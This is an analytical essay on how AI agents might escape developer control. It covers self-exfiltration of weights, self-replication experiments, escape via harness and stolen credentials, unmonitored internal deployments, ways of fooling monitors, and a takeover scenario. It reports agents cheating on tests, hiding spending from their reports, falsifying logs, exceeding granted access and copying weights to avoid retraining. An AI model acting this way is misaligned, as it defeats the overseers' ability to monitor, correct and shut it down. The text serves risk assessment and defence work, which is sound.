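The rate can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Restraint evidently does not rise steadily with capability.

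A low guessing rate doesn't always mean good self-knowledge, because a model that declines every hard question will have a low rate even if it cannot tell its good guesses from its bad ones. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* provides better evidence. It tests whether models can use their own confidence to make good choices, rather than relying on what they report about themselves. Leading models released since early 2024 are increasingly able to do this on factual and reasoning questions, and the probabilities they assign to their words hint at an internal signal of confidence.

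Predicting whether a plan will work is harder for an AI agent than recognising that it doesn't know a fact. The answer to a factual question is either in the model's weights or not, so a signal inside the model could reveal whether it has the answer. A plan's success also depends on software the agent has not seen and events that have not happened yet. Small errors in estimating each step also compound over a long plan. If a plan has 20 independent steps that must all work, and each has a 95% chance of working, the plan has a 36% chance of success. An agent that estimated 98% for each step would expect a 67% chance.

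It is even harder for an agent to predict whether anyone will notice what it is doing. It would have to know what the monitors look for, which its developer can keep secret, and how tired or busy the staff reading the alerts are. It also gets little feedback, because someone may flag it for review without it seeing anything like the error message that a failed program returns.

Barkan and colleagues acknowledge in a companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), that coding tasks are a weak stand-in for an escape attempt. Such tasks measure whether a model can write correct code, whereas an escape requires code that does harm without looking harmful.

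### What this means for the waiting argument

The waiting argument applies to well-calibrated agents, and none of the models in the coding studies was well calibrated. The smallest gap in the table is 34 points, for Claude Opus 4.5. If an agent overestimated its chance of success by that much and waited until its estimate reached 81%, its true chance would be 47%, so its first attempt would be more likely to fail than succeed.

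Agents' difficulty in telling which attempts will succeed also helps defenders. The companion post models an agent that meets a series of weak points in its developer's controls, tries only those it is most confident it can exploit, and permanently loses its chance if caught. The researchers used the coding tasks to represent these weak points and set the difficulty so that an agent choosing at random would escape 5% of the time. Many of the models would have escaped about twice as often, though the estimates are very uncertain. A patient agent with perfect self-knowledge could do far better by waiting for a near-certain success. Barkan and colleagues conclude that models' limited awareness of their own abilities currently reduces the risk from several kinds of misalignment, and warn that this could change fast.

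The absence of failed escapes is some evidence that a model doesn't have aims that call for escape, and it is stronger evidence if the model is overconfident. Suppose the chance that a model has such aims is 10% at the start of a year. If an overconfident model with these aims would fail visibly within the year 60% of the time, a year without a failure lowers that chance to about 4%. If a well-calibrated model with the same aims would fail visibly only 10% of the time, a year without a failure lowers the chance only to about 9%.

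I would not lean heavily on the more comforting figure, because an agent can wait without being well calibrated.

An agent can correct for overconfidence just by distrusting its own estimates, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to do after a handful of failed contracts. Barkan and colleagues point out in their companion post that future models will probably train on research showing that models overrate themselves, and could correct for it. The models' risk aversion also counteracts their overconfidence, since a risk-averse agent requires better odds before it acts.

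The evidence is also going out of date as new models are released. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 Google had released four models in seven weeks. Repeating the old tests on new models could be misleading, because an agent that solves 95% of the tasks can be overconfident by at most five percentage points on them. It might look well calibrated on those tests and still badly misjudge its chances at a task near the limit of its abilities, as an escape would probably be.

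Developers still have good reasons to improve calibration. Customers want an agent that stops and asks for help instead of confidently handing over broken work, and Hathidara trained for this purpose. Better calibration also raises benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. But an agent that learns to recognise which software faults it cannot fix may also get better at recognising which escapes would fail. The better agents get at this, the less developers can learn from a year without failed escapes.

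Better calibration would also help an agent to sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do), because a well-calibrated agent would hit the score it aimed for. Suppose an agent can answer 70% of the questions, believes it can answer 90%, and wants to score 60%. It will fail a third of the questions on purpose and end up with 47%. In the companion post's simulations, Claude Opus 4 aimed for GPT-4.1's score and landed below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, a result that would make an evaluator suspicious.

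Barkan and colleagues suggest a more direct measurement, in which models try to slip harmful code past a monitor and are asked how confident they are of succeeding. This would show how well a model can tell which attempts would go undetected, and developers could repeat it with each new model.

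## Agents that copy their own weights to outside computers

In a 2023 essay excerpted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, called self-exfiltration a key dangerous capability. His rule of thumb was that developers control a model if it runs on their own servers. Once a copy runs on someone else's servers, the developer can ask the owner to switch it off, but the owner may refuse or never reply. Leike thought an escape was probably impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down.

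Leike also distinguished a model's ability to copy itself out from its willingness to do so. A model that had the ability might never use it, but its developer would then be relying on the model's aims to prevent it. Even a model that would not copy itself out on its own initiative might do so if an employee or an outside hacker ordered it to.

An agent acting for itself needs a reason to copy its weights elsewhere. It then has to reach the machines that hold the weights, move very large files past limits on outgoing data, find hardware that can run them, pay for that hardware or steal it, and keep running while people search for it. Failure at any stage can end the attempt, so the chance of success is no higher than the chance of getting through the hardest stage.

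### A reason to leave

Most of the evidence about whether models would try to copy their weights comes from staged tests in which a model finds out that its developer plans to change or replace it. Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card* quotes OpenAI's finding that o1 tried to copy out its supposed weights and overwrite the new model in 2% of cases where it found memos calling it misaligned and saying that a new model would supersede it.

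Other tests produced much higher rates. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues with Claude 3 Opus. The model was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The threat of retraining is the kind of reason for copying its weights that the decision rule for waiting would predict, but the researchers had to supply that threat.

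Agents may also copy themselves for ordinary reasons. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports tests of more than 20 agents under realistic working pressures. Air and colleagues say that over half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster, a group of machines that share work. An agent that starts extra copies to keep up with its workload does not necessarily have a reason to leave its developer.

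Without such prompting, attempts are rare or absent. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is reassuring about most models, but it doesn't rule out a model that is waiting to make an attempt. Air and colleagues expect the motive to self-replicate to grow stronger as developers train agents for longer tasks.

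### Reaching the weights

An AI company has a strong commercial reason to guard the inference servers that hold the weights, since a competitor with a copy would have the company's most valuable product.

Research makes this stage easier for an agent because researchers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and need to load them for experiments. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the model family involved into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. Those locations may have had weaker protection than the servers that handle customers' requests.

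An agent that works on the company's own software has another advantage over an outside hacker, because it can read internal documentation as part of its job.

### Getting very large files out

The larger of the two main Qwen models that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 gigabytes. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so anyone can download the weights. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, the model would take about 16 minutes to send. Developers of the best proprietary models do not publish how large those models are, but a hypothetical 5-terabyte one would take about 11 hours over the same connection.

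A limit on outgoing data can make copying take much longer. If a server may send only 50 gigabytes a day, copying the Qwen model takes two and a half days and copying the larger model takes 100. In 100 days, a developer might well notice the traffic or replace the model with a newer one.

Such limits are practical because the text that a model writes is tiny compared with its weights. If an average answer is 5 kilobytes, weights of 5 terabytes are as large as a billion answers. A large company might send that many answers in a day, so a limit on its total traffic would achieve little. But if 10,000 servers share the work, each sends only half a gigabyte a day, and at that rate one server would need 27 years to send the weights.

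The limits are harder to apply to research machines, where there may be good reasons to move large files. An agent could also try to take something smaller than the full model. Air and colleagues mention distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. But the smaller model would probably be less capable and might not share the original's aims.

### Finding hardware that can run the model

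Running the stolen weights requires a machine with enough memory on suitable chips. An H100, a chip that datacentres commonly use for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 5-terabyte model would need at least 63 H100s working together. The smaller of the two main Qwen models runs on a single A100, an older chip.

An agent could rent the chips or break into a machine that already has them. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the second option in an experiment published in May 2026 (Air et al.). The researchers put an agent on one machine and a web application with a deliberate security flaw on another. They told the agent to break into the second machine, obtain login details, copy a model and its harness to that machine, and start the new copy. The agent knew the target's address but had to find the flaw itself. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy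 answered questions.

The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen instead, because their own weights are not publicly available (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*).

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Success rate when it did not refuse | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
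| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |

News reports generally gave success rates that exclude refusals. Those rates are the right measure of ability, but the last column is a better guide to what a model does when someone simply asks. Refusals were not a dependable safeguard, because they varied with how the researchers described the task. The samples are also small. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 65% to 90%.

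The rate rose from 6% to 81% in less than a year because agents got better at the routine engineering of transferring a model and getting it to work. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but ended up with a working copy in only two. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, also broke in every time and usually got as far as moving the files and starting the server, but the new copy answered in only 6 of 37 runs. The targets were too easy to show whether hacking skill improved as well.

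Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% for the second step of a chain and 6% for the third.

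In some runs the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often. A proprietary model trying to copy itself would not have this option, because its weights are not public.

The experiment therefore covers only part of an escape. The researchers supplied a reason to copy the weights, the weights themselves and a target computer with suitable chips, and nothing limited outgoing data. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding vulnerable machines that have suitable chips and are reachable from the internet.

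### How security experts responded

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, agreed that this was probably the first time an AI model had hacked into a new server and copied itself there. But in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore reports that O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought even a medium level of monitoring could make the results much less frightening. Sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would be very easy to notice.

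Two other experts made similar points in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion steps, and said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate because it needs too much hardware. He thought criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks were a more urgent problem. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption, called the result "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer). He thought the speed of improvement was the new part.

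The objection about noise is strong for an ordinary office network, where a 100-gigabyte transfer stands out, but weaker for the machines an escaping model would target. Air and colleagues point out that companies working with AI routinely move large models between servers. The agents in their experiment also used several transfer methods, so there was no single pattern to look for. A small company that rents a few chips and has nobody reading its logs might not notice the transfer.

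Watkins's point about size holds for the largest models, but size offers less protection as smaller models improve. Qwen3.6-27B, which Air and colleagues say is small enough for high-end consumer hardware, did better than Qwen3.5-122B, which has more than four times as many parameters. But Qwen3.6-27B's weights are already public, so nobody needs to steal them, and a person who wants the model to spread can tell it to.

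### Paying for it

Renting avoids a break-in but requires money. Air and colleagues put the price of one A100 at $1–2 an hour, or about $9,000–18,000 a year. Two H100s together cost $5–8 an hour. At that rate, the 63 H100s needed for a 5-terabyte model would cost $1.4–2.2 million a year.

Leike expected an escaped model to find a way to make money, possibly through crime, and pay its computing bills. An agent capable of escaping could probably earn enough to rent one chip by writing software. Getting millions of dollars would be harder, but skilled hackers do steal that much. North Korean groups stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

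A little evidence suggests that agents will take money they need. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reports that an OpenAI model without funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Test cryptocurrency is normally worthless, and the model spent it to finish an assigned task, so the incident is weak evidence about whether an agent could support itself.

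Researchers disagree about how easily the authorities could stop an agent from paying for rented computers. Some think this would be fairly easy, though it would be hard to stop the agent from committing profitable crimes. Others doubt it, because many firms rent out machines with eight H100s and a seller has little reason to suspect any one customer. An order for eight such machines, linked together and running all year, would attract more attention. The largest models are therefore the hardest to pay for discreetly, as well as the hardest to move.

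### Surviving a search

A copy that gets this far would usually have time to replicate again before anyone detects it. In Air and colleagues' experiment, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a security firm's finding that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder.

Palisade Research also built a simulator to estimate how far copies might spread if they found targets as easily as in the experiment. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulation for Claude Opus reached 13,000 copies within twelve hours. The researchers present this as an upper limit because the simulator assumes weak defences and an endless supply of suitable machines.

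A simple calculation gives about the same number and shows how much it depends on those assumptions. If every copy attacks a new machine every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the number of copies grows by 81% a round. After 16 rounds, or twelve hours, one copy has become 1.81¹⁶, or about 13,000. With a 10% success rate, it has become 1.1¹⁶, or fewer than five.

Growth depends just as much on how quickly defenders remove copies. At a success rate of 81%, they would have to shut down about 45% of the copies in every 45-minute round to stop the growth. At 10%, they would have to shut down only about 9%. Finding even that many would be difficult without automatic detection, but a low success rate gives defenders more time to react before there are many copies.

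National borders hinder the search for an agent's copies more than they hinder the agent. In The Decoder, Palisade Research warned of a "jurisdictional nightmare", because the agent could copy itself to another country as easily as to a nearby machine. Switching off every copy would require the cooperation of authorities and hosting firms in each country where one was running.

The searchers also have some advantages. Few places have 63 linked H100s to spare, and someone pays the electricity bill at each of them. The developer still has the original model and can run tests to learn how it behaves when it tries to hide. Leike thought an escaped copy would probably be unable to compete with leading companies at building better models, so its relative influence would shrink. This argument is stronger in 2026, when the best companies release new models every few weeks or months. However, Leike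 also warned that a model that gets past tighter security will be more capable and can do more harm.

### Forecasts of autonomous replication

In 2024, METR described "rogue replication" as a separate class of threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown without human direction. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench to measure how close models were to doing this. It tests whether models can obtain resources, copy out weights, set them up on new hardware and stay there for a long time. They found that the five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although the models could do many of the parts. With ten tries at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

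UK AISI, which published the tests, cautions that a model that fails some of the necessary tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine them. A year later, the Palisade experiment provided some of the missing evidence by testing several of the steps in one continuous run against easy targets.

Sustained hacking campaigns last for weeks or longer, so we can roughly estimate when an agent might complete the whole process against serious defences by asking when agents will handle tasks that take a human expert a month. In early 2026, the best measured model could finish software tasks that take an expert about six and a half hours, and that figure was doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, agents would reach a month of work, or about 190 hours, in late 2028. On a separate trend for hacking tasks, which started lower,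 they would reach it in 2030.

Both dates now look too late. By November 2026, the best public models had reached tasks a working week long. Tasks a month long are a little over two doublings beyond that, which would take about eight months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. This moves the first estimate to the middle of 2027.

This forecast covers the timing of only one of the capabilities an agent would need. A 50% chance of success is too low for steps where a single mistake alerts the defenders, and time horizons are weak evidence of whether an agent can stay hidden for months. Defenders will also have better agents by then.

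Developers, however, now give autonomous replication less weight in their own safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so this ability alone no longer delays a release.

### Did OpenAI's weights leave?

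OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Some commentators asked what else the company might have missed. They wanted OpenAI to show that no copy of the model was running on an outside computer, and said that developers should have to show this after every sandbox escape. They did not think a copy was likely, but they objected that AI companies and their critics were settling for "probably fine", while other dangerous industries have to provide detailed evidence that a disaster is extremely improbable.

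Others thought the demand made little sense without some sign that weights had been copied out. The inference servers, which hold the weights, are almost certainly separate from the machines where agents run code, and companies protect them far more carefully. An agent moving through its developer's internal systems should also trigger more alerts than one that escapes a sandbox. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face hardly changes the probability that weights were copied out, because leaving the sandbox does not bring an agent any closer to the weights.

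OpenAI's technical report, released in late August, makes that last step less secure. On July 19, about a week after the attack, agents took full control of the machine running their sandbox and moved on to connected systems. In a separate test the same day, agents became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. They obtained credentials for services that manage the company's secrets and identities in the cloud, and opened connections that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. These events show that agents got well beyond their sandboxes, but not that any agent reached weights.

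The independent review could not settle the question because it did not cover the events of July 19. Forlini notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to July 13. The security company CrowdStrike did help OpenAI check the key findings of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI locked down the weights of the model family by July 23. Fortune (2026) reports that the company deactivated and encrypted the prototype that led the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps make a later theft harder but don't rule out an earlier one. On July 29, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic, so its first list of running copies had been incomplete.

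The people who thought theft unlikely are probably right. But they assume the systems worked as intended, and in July the systems repeatedly behaved in unexpected ways. The size of the weights makes a direct check possible. If all the machines that could reach the weights together sent out less data than the weights contain, no complete copy left. The traffic records would have to come from equipment the agents could not alter, since the July agents worked on doctoring the logs of their own actions. An outside auditor could compare the totals without publishing the size of the model, which seems a modest request after an escape that went unnoticed for days.

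### Escape by harness and credentials

Proof that the weights had stayed put would not rule out an escape. An agent's harness and notes are small files. If the agent copies them to an outside computer and the harness there can send requests to the model, the agent can keep working with its memory intact. The model stays where it is and answers requests as usual, but the software that decides what to do with the answers is now out of the developer's reach.

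This avoids the hardest stages of self-exfiltration. The agent never has to reach the stored weights. Ten megabytes of notes is 1/500,000 the size of a 5-terabyte model, so a limit on outgoing data will not stop the notes from leaving. The harness can run on a cheap computer without special chips, and the agent pays only for the requests it makes.

An agent that runs on an outside computer but still calls the developer's model is vulnerable because every request goes through the developer's servers. The developer can read the requests, close the account or withdraw the model, and any of these could stop the agent even if nobody finds the outside computer. To keep going, the agent would need a steady supply of new accounts or stolen credentials.

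How exposed the agent is depends on whether the public can use the model. If the developer has not released it, the agent needs stolen internal credentials, and its requests may stand out among those of a few hundred staff. If the model is sold to the public, the agent can pay for access and hide among millions of customers. But it also faces the commercial product's safeguards, which the models in the July tests did not have. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe.

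The July agents had already done several of the things this would require. They stored files and credentials in an outside account and left useful material behind for others. On July 19, agents running a different model found a protected signing key and the code for using it, which they used to create new administrator credentials for the server that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages. As OpenAI's report notes, agents that can make new credentials whenever they like do not need to leave a hidden program running. The agents did all of this to help with their tests, and running a harness on an outside computer would have been a further step.

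An agent that leaves in this way may also lose any aims of its own when the developer retires the model, because those aims are mostly in the weights, which it does not possess. It can then connect its harness to another model, such as an open-weight model on a rented chip. Claude Opus 4.6 did something close to this in the Palisade experiment, where it left a working Qwen model on the new machine. The new model would have the old agent's notes, but it would pursue the old agent's aims only if it was willing to.

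## Agents running unmonitored inside the developer's own systems

An agent that stays on its developer's computers avoids most of the difficulties of self-exfiltration. It doesn't have to smuggle out huge files, find chips or pay rent for them, because the company already runs the model on suitable hardware. It only needs a way to run copies that nobody is watching.

An internal rogue deployment needs a harness, a machine to run it on and access to a model. An agent that helps a researcher may already have most of these. Staff at technology companies often let agents act without asking permission at each step, so the agents can do whatever the staff can, as Rob Wiblin explains in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Staff can usually start jobs in the company's cloud, and the system that monitors agents may not cover all of those jobs. An agent could start an unmonitored job,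 run a harness in it and use the harness to send requests to a model that the researcher is allowed to use.

In this scenario, the weights stay on the developer's systems. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to the weights, which would obstruct an agent trying to copy them. But an agent can send requests to a running model without access to the weights, so this rule would not stop it from running unmonitored.

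In Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, Ryan Greenblatt groups internal rogue deployments with other breaches of a company's basic security rules. An agent that writes the company's inference code could let some requests bypass the monitor. It could also run a large training job without declaring it as one. Some of these breaches involve no hacking in the usual sense, because the agent would be misusing access it already had.

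### METR's assessment of four companies

The best public evidence on whether agents could do this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which the companies could not veto.

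METR assessed companies instead of individual models because testing a model cannot show whether its developer's security would stop it. METR sorted the evidence into the three things an agent would need to cause harm: means (what harmful actions it could take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards).

METR also asked how robust a rogue deployment could be. A minimal one escapes casual notice, but a serious search would find it. A more robust one could operate at significant scale and stay hidden while the company investigated. The most robust would keep running even after the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

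The evidence on whether agents had the means to run unmonitored was mixed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that they completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress, as in finding software flaws or rebuilding a program. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. In one test Wiblin describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs.

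David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude. He collected 16 strategies that would work against the company's monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. This measure is rough, since a model that got half of the 32 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. But the models also made elementary mistakes, with some trying to hide messages from a monitor in an encoding that the monitor could read just as easily.

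Most of the evidence on motive is about cheating. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model was told to use GPT-3.5 through a particular account, but the account had no credit left. The model noted that the scorer checked only the output, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. Wiblin thinks this need for computing power is the main reason a model might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026.

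An agent that takes extra chips just to finish a task has a much weaker motive than one that wants independence, and it has no obvious reason to defend its deployment against an investigation. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

Rein disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. He also found that an agent could probably set up an unmonitored deployment large enough to run about one copy of a leading model. Anthropic has been fixing these weaknesses as they are found. Even with the weaknesses, Rein expected the company to catch a misaligned Claude within a few days, or weeks at most, because the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything. If the chances of catching each action are independent, a monitor that catches only 2% of harmful actions has a 64% chance of catching at least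 one of 50 and a 98% chance of catching at least one of 200.

Rein also had an advantage over the models because he could plan in private. The best models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and METR says monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had read his notes. This protection depends on the reasoning staying readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, told US senators that models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor (Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

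### The incident catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four grades, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The top grade is for agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

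In 25 of the cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

The catalogue includes no cases of agents erasing logs, but an agent that erased its traces would be unlikely to end up in it. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The agents in the Hugging Face attack later worked on falsifying their own records.

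The catalogue also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks the cases came from. METR found 18 of the cases in its own evaluations, after quickly searching more than 100 examples of cheating for the most interesting ones. Companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (its reports on new models) and three from OpenAI. This difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave.

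### Limits of a voluntary study

Companies could leave METR's study partway through, for any reason, without the public learning of it, so readers cannot tell whether any did. If a company with bad results dropped out, the results from the remaining four would make the industry look safer than it is.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. The broad finding is probably sound, but METR does not identify which company has the weakest monitoring.

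METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second Frontier Risk Report had appeared by early December. The work it has published since covers less ground:

- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one part of a company document. They had no other evidence from the company, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.
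- In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The March findings are therefore becoming outdated, and nothing has replaced them. If agents' time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it grew more than fourfold between mid-March and mid-November. METR's reassurance rested in large part on agents' weak judgment, which still lags. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

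METR predicted in May that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust in the coming months. The closest thing to a test of that prediction came in July, when agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) attributes this to the third in a series of agent groups and describes it as more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so they were running with permission, but they used their access in ways that nobody had authorised. It is therefore unclear whether this was a rogue deployment.

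*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that OpenAI's internal failures became known only because its agents hacked another company. An internal rogue deployment has no outside victim to report it, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

### Is an internal deployment worse than an escape?

Greenblatt ranks the threats that a developer should guard against if its agents might be misaligned:

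| Priority | Aim |
|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent or catch internal rogue deployments |
| 2 | Get useful work from agents without sabotage, starting with safety research that people can easily check |
| 3 | Prevent or catch other security failures, including self-exfiltration |
| 4 | Prevent substantial manipulation of people |
| 5 | Stop agents from sandbagging on tests of their abilities or manipulating experiments on them |
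| 6 | Get unsabotaged work on tasks that are hard to check, such as strategic advice |
| 7 | Prevent flagrant large-scale harm, such as terrorism or hacking of outsiders, by agents that are not in a rogue deployment |

This order reflects priority, not likelihood. Flagrant harm comes last partly because Greenblatt thinks it may be very easy to prevent.

Internal deployments come first because they could give agents computing power and access to the developer's systems. In Greenblatt's worst case, a group of agents secretly uses, say, 25% of a company's computing power and can tamper with anything running in its datacentre. Such a group could do its own AI research, plan cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It could also sabotage the company's safety research and the training of its next models, so it would in effect control the company's core operations.

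An escaped copy would find it very hard to match this. If the company had a million H100s, renting a quarter of that number at the prices given earlier would cost $5.5–8.8 billion a year, several times what North Korean groups stole in cryptocurrency in 2025. The copy would probably fall behind the leading companies, as Leike expected, and would have no privileged access to any of them.

In the small deployments that METR considered plausible, however, one hidden copy inside the company has about as much computing power as one copy on rented chips outside, and the company can shut it down more easily. Its remaining advantage is being inside the company's systems, where it might be able to weaken security, gain more permissions and grow. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on whether a small deployment can become a large one before anyone finds it.

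A company that is short of chips should notice if a quarter of them are being used for unexplained work. Greenblatt argues that it becomes less likely to notice once AI systems do most of its research, because people will then know much less about what is running and why. Companies are moving in that direction. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still lead most of it. Greenblatt calls the feasibility of large hidden deployments "quite unclear" and would like security experts to study it.

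Escaped copies also have advantages. One could overcome its main handicap, a lack of chips, by allying with a government that has plenty of them but failed to steal the model. It could also make a pause in AI development unworkable by continuing to improve itself while everyone else had stopped. If attacking is much easier than defending, for instance with biological weapons, even a poorly equipped copy could be lethal.

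The danger from an escaped copy therefore depends on whether anyone intends to pause. Redwood Research's ranking is for a developer prepared to do something like pause for six months to reduce the risk. For a less willing developer, Greenblatt would put useful work first, because that developer may be unable to prevent internal deployments. If a pause of more than five years seemed likely, he might move self-exfiltration above useful work, but he would keep internal deployments first.

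OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that they had slowed some training to improve safety, as the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. That is far from a five-year pause, so Greenblatt's reasoning still supports ranking internal deployments ahead of escapes. The case for changing the order would be stronger if governments agreed to a long pause.

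### From a foothold to control of the company

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 28, 2026), Cotra, one of the attack's outside investigators, describes how an internal deployment could lead to a takeover. In this scenario, agents first set up a covert and lasting deployment inside an AI company. They recruit newer, more capable models, try to align them with the group's interests, and compromise the company's security and monitoring. The newer models then strengthen and expand the deployment.

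Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to the same agents, until they control its operations and the development of its future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend fully on these systems, which would give the group a way to seize power by force.

Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be able to establish the initial deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. This forecast covers only the first step, though some readers took it to mean that a takeover would happen by then. It goes further than METR's finding in May because it concerns a deployment that persists, while the minimal deployment in METR's finding would probably not survive an investigation.

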